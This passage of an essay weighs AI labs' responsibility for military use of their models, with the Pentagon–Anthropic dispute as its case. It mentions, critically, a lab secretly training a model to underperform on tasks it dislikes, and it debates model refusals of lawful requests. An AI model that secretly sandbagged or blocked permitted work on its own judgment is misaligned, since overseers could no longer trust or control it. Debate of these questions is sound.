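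Anthropic was concerned that AI could let a democratic government watch its own citizens in ways their laws do not prevent, and mentioning only Americans makes sense for that purpose. But complicity does not depend on the victim's nationality. Someone in Gaza or Tehran whose calls are archived has as good a complaint against the company that helped as someone in Ohio would. Anthropic's two limits are narrow, which weakens both the Pentagon's claim that they would cripple the military and any claim that they keep Anthropic clear of wrongdoing in war.

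### What other companies allow

Hegseth's memorandum covers every new AI contract, so Anthropic's competitors have presumably accepted its wording in theirs. They have said different things publicly about the limits.

OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. When it announced its own classified agreement with the Pentagon, hours after the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, it accepted all lawful purposes but listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It planned to enforce them by running the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and involving security-cleared staff. In a memo to Anthropic employees, Amodei called this arrangement "safety theater". But if OpenAI's filters work, they give it more control over military use than Anthropic ever had over Claude on classified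 networks. They could also block a lawful request at a critical moment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that whether they approved of particular operations was not their decision to make: "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript that CNBC saw and Techdirt quotes.

Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but withdrew the pledge in February 2025. Meta has also dropped its ban on military use, and it has little power to enforce any limits that remain in the licence for its published Llama models. The military uses Grok, from the SpaceX-owned xAI, inside Maven, which suggests that xAI's terms allow work on targeting.

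Microsoft has the broadest rule on surveillance, though it does not cover targeting. Its president said in 2025 that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country, so the rule protects foreigners, unlike Anthropic's red line. Microsoft enforced the rule that year by cutting off some of the Israeli defence ministry's services.

An all-lawful-uses term forbids the strike in variant B because the strike is unlawful, so a commander who ordered it would be breaking the contract as well as the laws of war. The term differs from a red line in permitting uses that are lawful but wrong, or lawful but beyond what the model can do safely. It also leaves the customer to decide what is lawful, often in secret.

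### The case for leaving it to governments

Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funding for a war, and courts can try officers who break the law. But the public does not elect the chief executive of an AI company, so the families of soldiers who die because a model refused a request cannot vote him out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority of the appeals court in Washington held that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Amodei partly agrees, having said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

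Companies also differ in what they refuse to support. Many people share Anthropic's unease about autonomous weapons, but another company might refuse to help defend an ally because its owners have investments in the country attacking it. An army with ten suppliers could have ten sets of rules and discover during an attack how they conflict.

Suppliers usually know less than the military does, so a request that looks sinister to an engineer may be reasonable to an officer who has seen the intelligence behind it. Some autonomy is also defensive, as when drones attack a ship faster than anyone can approve shots at them. A company that bans all autonomous firing may endanger the crew.

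### The case for private refusal

The law permits many things that it would be wrong to help with. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that CIA interrogators could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. A company that supplied the equipment with the government's written assurance would still have helped to torture someone. A government that wants to do wrong can sometimes change the law first, or ask its own lawyers to interpret it generously. Complicity depends on whether the act is wrong, so a supplier cannot leave that judgment to its customer.

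A laboratory that refuses a military use cannot prevent it if the government can buy from another company. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from. Being elected does not entitle a government to every citizen's help. A doctor may refuse to take part in a lawful execution, and the state then has to find another doctor or do without one. If a government cannot do without a product, the legislature can pass a law requiring companies to supply it, and voters and courts can then examine that law.

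The developer has seen its model fail in testing, so it also knows things about the model that the army does not. If the developer says the model is not reliable enough to choose targets alone, an army that overrules it puts its own soldiers at risk as well as civilians.

How convincing each side is depends on how easily the government can replace the supplier. A refusal prevents very little if the government can switch suppliers tomorrow, though it also leaves policy with elected officials. If nobody else can supply the product, a refusal may prevent a great deal, but it gives a private company power over national policy. Anthropic was close to being the only possible supplier early in 2026, before its rivals reached the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon's alarm was more reasonable in March than it would have been in June.

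How a laboratory refuses also matters. If it openly declines a use before the work starts, the government can still choose what to do. If it lets an army come to depend on a model and then withdraws it in the middle of a battle, or secretly trains the model to perform badly at tasks the laboratory dislikes, it takes that choice away from officials. A laboratory should therefore tell customers before the sale what its model will decline to do, and make the model's refusals explicit. In return, the government should be free to drop the laboratory, but not to punish it by restricting its business with other customers.

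### Harms that a refusal allows

If a laboratory refuses, the army may use worse software, and people may die as a result. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case much like that of Glover's scientist, except that the man who would take the job instead is more enthusiastic about the weapons. Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.

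Suppose a laboratory refuses to supply a model that would put the wrong building on a target list 5 times in 100, and the army instead uses one that would do so 8 times in 100. Over 1,000 strikes, the refusal leads to 30 more strikes on the wrong building. The army that chose the worse model and the officers who approved the strikes are responsible for them, and the laboratory is not an accomplice because it contributed nothing. But it foresaw the additional strikes and could have prevented them, so it needs a better reason for refusing than a wish to avoid involvement.

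The figure of 30 also depends on the army striking just as often with either model. If the better model let it strike 1,600 targets instead of 1,000, the extra strikes would cancel the gain. A laboratory that sells its model in order to save civilians should therefore ask how many more strikes the model will make possible.

Refusing is hardest to justify when the work is defensive and nobody else can do it. If an invaded country asks for help detecting missiles aimed at its cities, and the only laboratory that can help refuses because it dislikes all military work, people will die whom it could have saved with little sacrifice. Gardner's view that people have as much reason to prevent a stranger's wrong as to avoid committing it themselves is very persuasive here, because the laboratory has the control that bystanders usually lack.

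By contrast, a laboratory that refuses a use because its model is unreliable is trying to prevent deaths, so it does not face the same conflict. It may still worry that a rival will supply a less reliable model. It can reduce that risk without taking part by publishing its test results or explaining the failures it found to whoever takes over the work.

### Whether a laboratory should look

A laboratory that does sell has to decide how closely to monitor its customer. Monitoring can reduce the laboratory's contribution to misuse, because the laboratory can stop serving a unit that misuses the model. But monitoring also tells the laboratory more about how the model is used, which makes it more responsible for whatever it goes on supplying, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to monitor.

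Advice not to monitor military use helps only a laboratory that would keep supplying its model whatever it found. A laboratory that finds a unit striking occupied homes and cuts it off will contribute less to those strikes than if it had never looked. One that finds this and keeps supplying the unit is more to blame than if it had not known, but it could avoid that added blame by stopping. Refusing an easy check for fear of the result is wilful blindness, so it does not protect the laboratory from blame either.

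The lawyer has a point about managers who are merely careless, since they usually avoid conviction. Legislators could correct this by giving a company a defence if it looked for misuse, reported what it found and promptly stopped supplying the unit responsible. A company that did this would then be no worse off in court than one that had never checked.

Monitoring will also produce false alarms. Suppose a laboratory serves 50 military units, two of which misuse its model, and its monitoring system flags 90% of the units that misuse the model and 5% of those that do not. On average, it will flag 1.8 units that misuse the model and 2.4 that do not, so more than half of the flagged units will have done nothing wrong. The laboratory should therefore question a flagged unit rather than end its contract because of the flag alone.

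On a classified network the laboratory may see nothing. Because the monitor in Claude Gov cannot block requests, it cannot cause a shutdown like the one that worried Katsas. But its risk scores are useful only if somebody reads them, and Anthropic cannot. The army's own inspectors could read them and tell the laboratory every few months how many high-risk requests each unit had made, without revealing any plans. The laboratory could then ask about a unit whose number had tripled. The army would have to spend some staff time and give up a little secrecy. The main weakness is that the inspectors work for the same department as the officers they are checking.

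### When to withdraw

Withdrawing a model reduces only the laboratory's future contribution, and soldiers who rely on the model can die if it is withdrawn abruptly. A laboratory should therefore agree with the buyer before the sale on what would make it stop service and how much notice it will give. The contract could say, for example, that the laboratory will stop serving a unit if independent investigators report two unlawful strikes by that unit and the ministry does not explain them within 30 days. The rest of the army would keep the model, much as Microsoft disabled some of its services to Israel and left others running.

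Managers who have agreed to a rule like this in advance will find it harder to invent reasons for waiting, and the army can plan for it. The notice period has to depend on how bad the conduct is. Six months may be fair to an army that only wants to change suppliers, but it would give a unit that kills civilians every week six more months of help.

Many ministries will refuse such a clause, and the Pentagon's insistence on all lawful uses suggests it would too. The laboratory must then decide whether to sell without it. On a classified network, it would keep only the power to withhold the next version. If it signs a long contract that promises every new version without conditions, it gives up that power too.

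### Whether to publish the weights

A laboratory that publishes a model's weights knows less about its users, but this does little to excuse it, because it chose to give up the ability to check. It also loses all the choices above, so it may contribute to wrongs committed by armies it would never have sold to.

Keeping the weights private has disadvantages too. Independent researchers can't examine the model as thoroughly, and small countries may need a foreign company's permission to defend themselves. The dispute over Claude has also given armies a new reason to prefer models with published weights. No supplier can change or withdraw a copy they already hold, though their enemies can download the same model.

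Before publishing a model's weights, a laboratory could test whether the model finds and ranks targets much better than existing open models. If it does, the laboratory could first offer access through its own servers, where it can see and stop misuse, and publish the weights once similar models are available elsewhere. Researchers would have to wait, perhaps for a year, but the laboratory can still publish later if its fears prove exaggerated.
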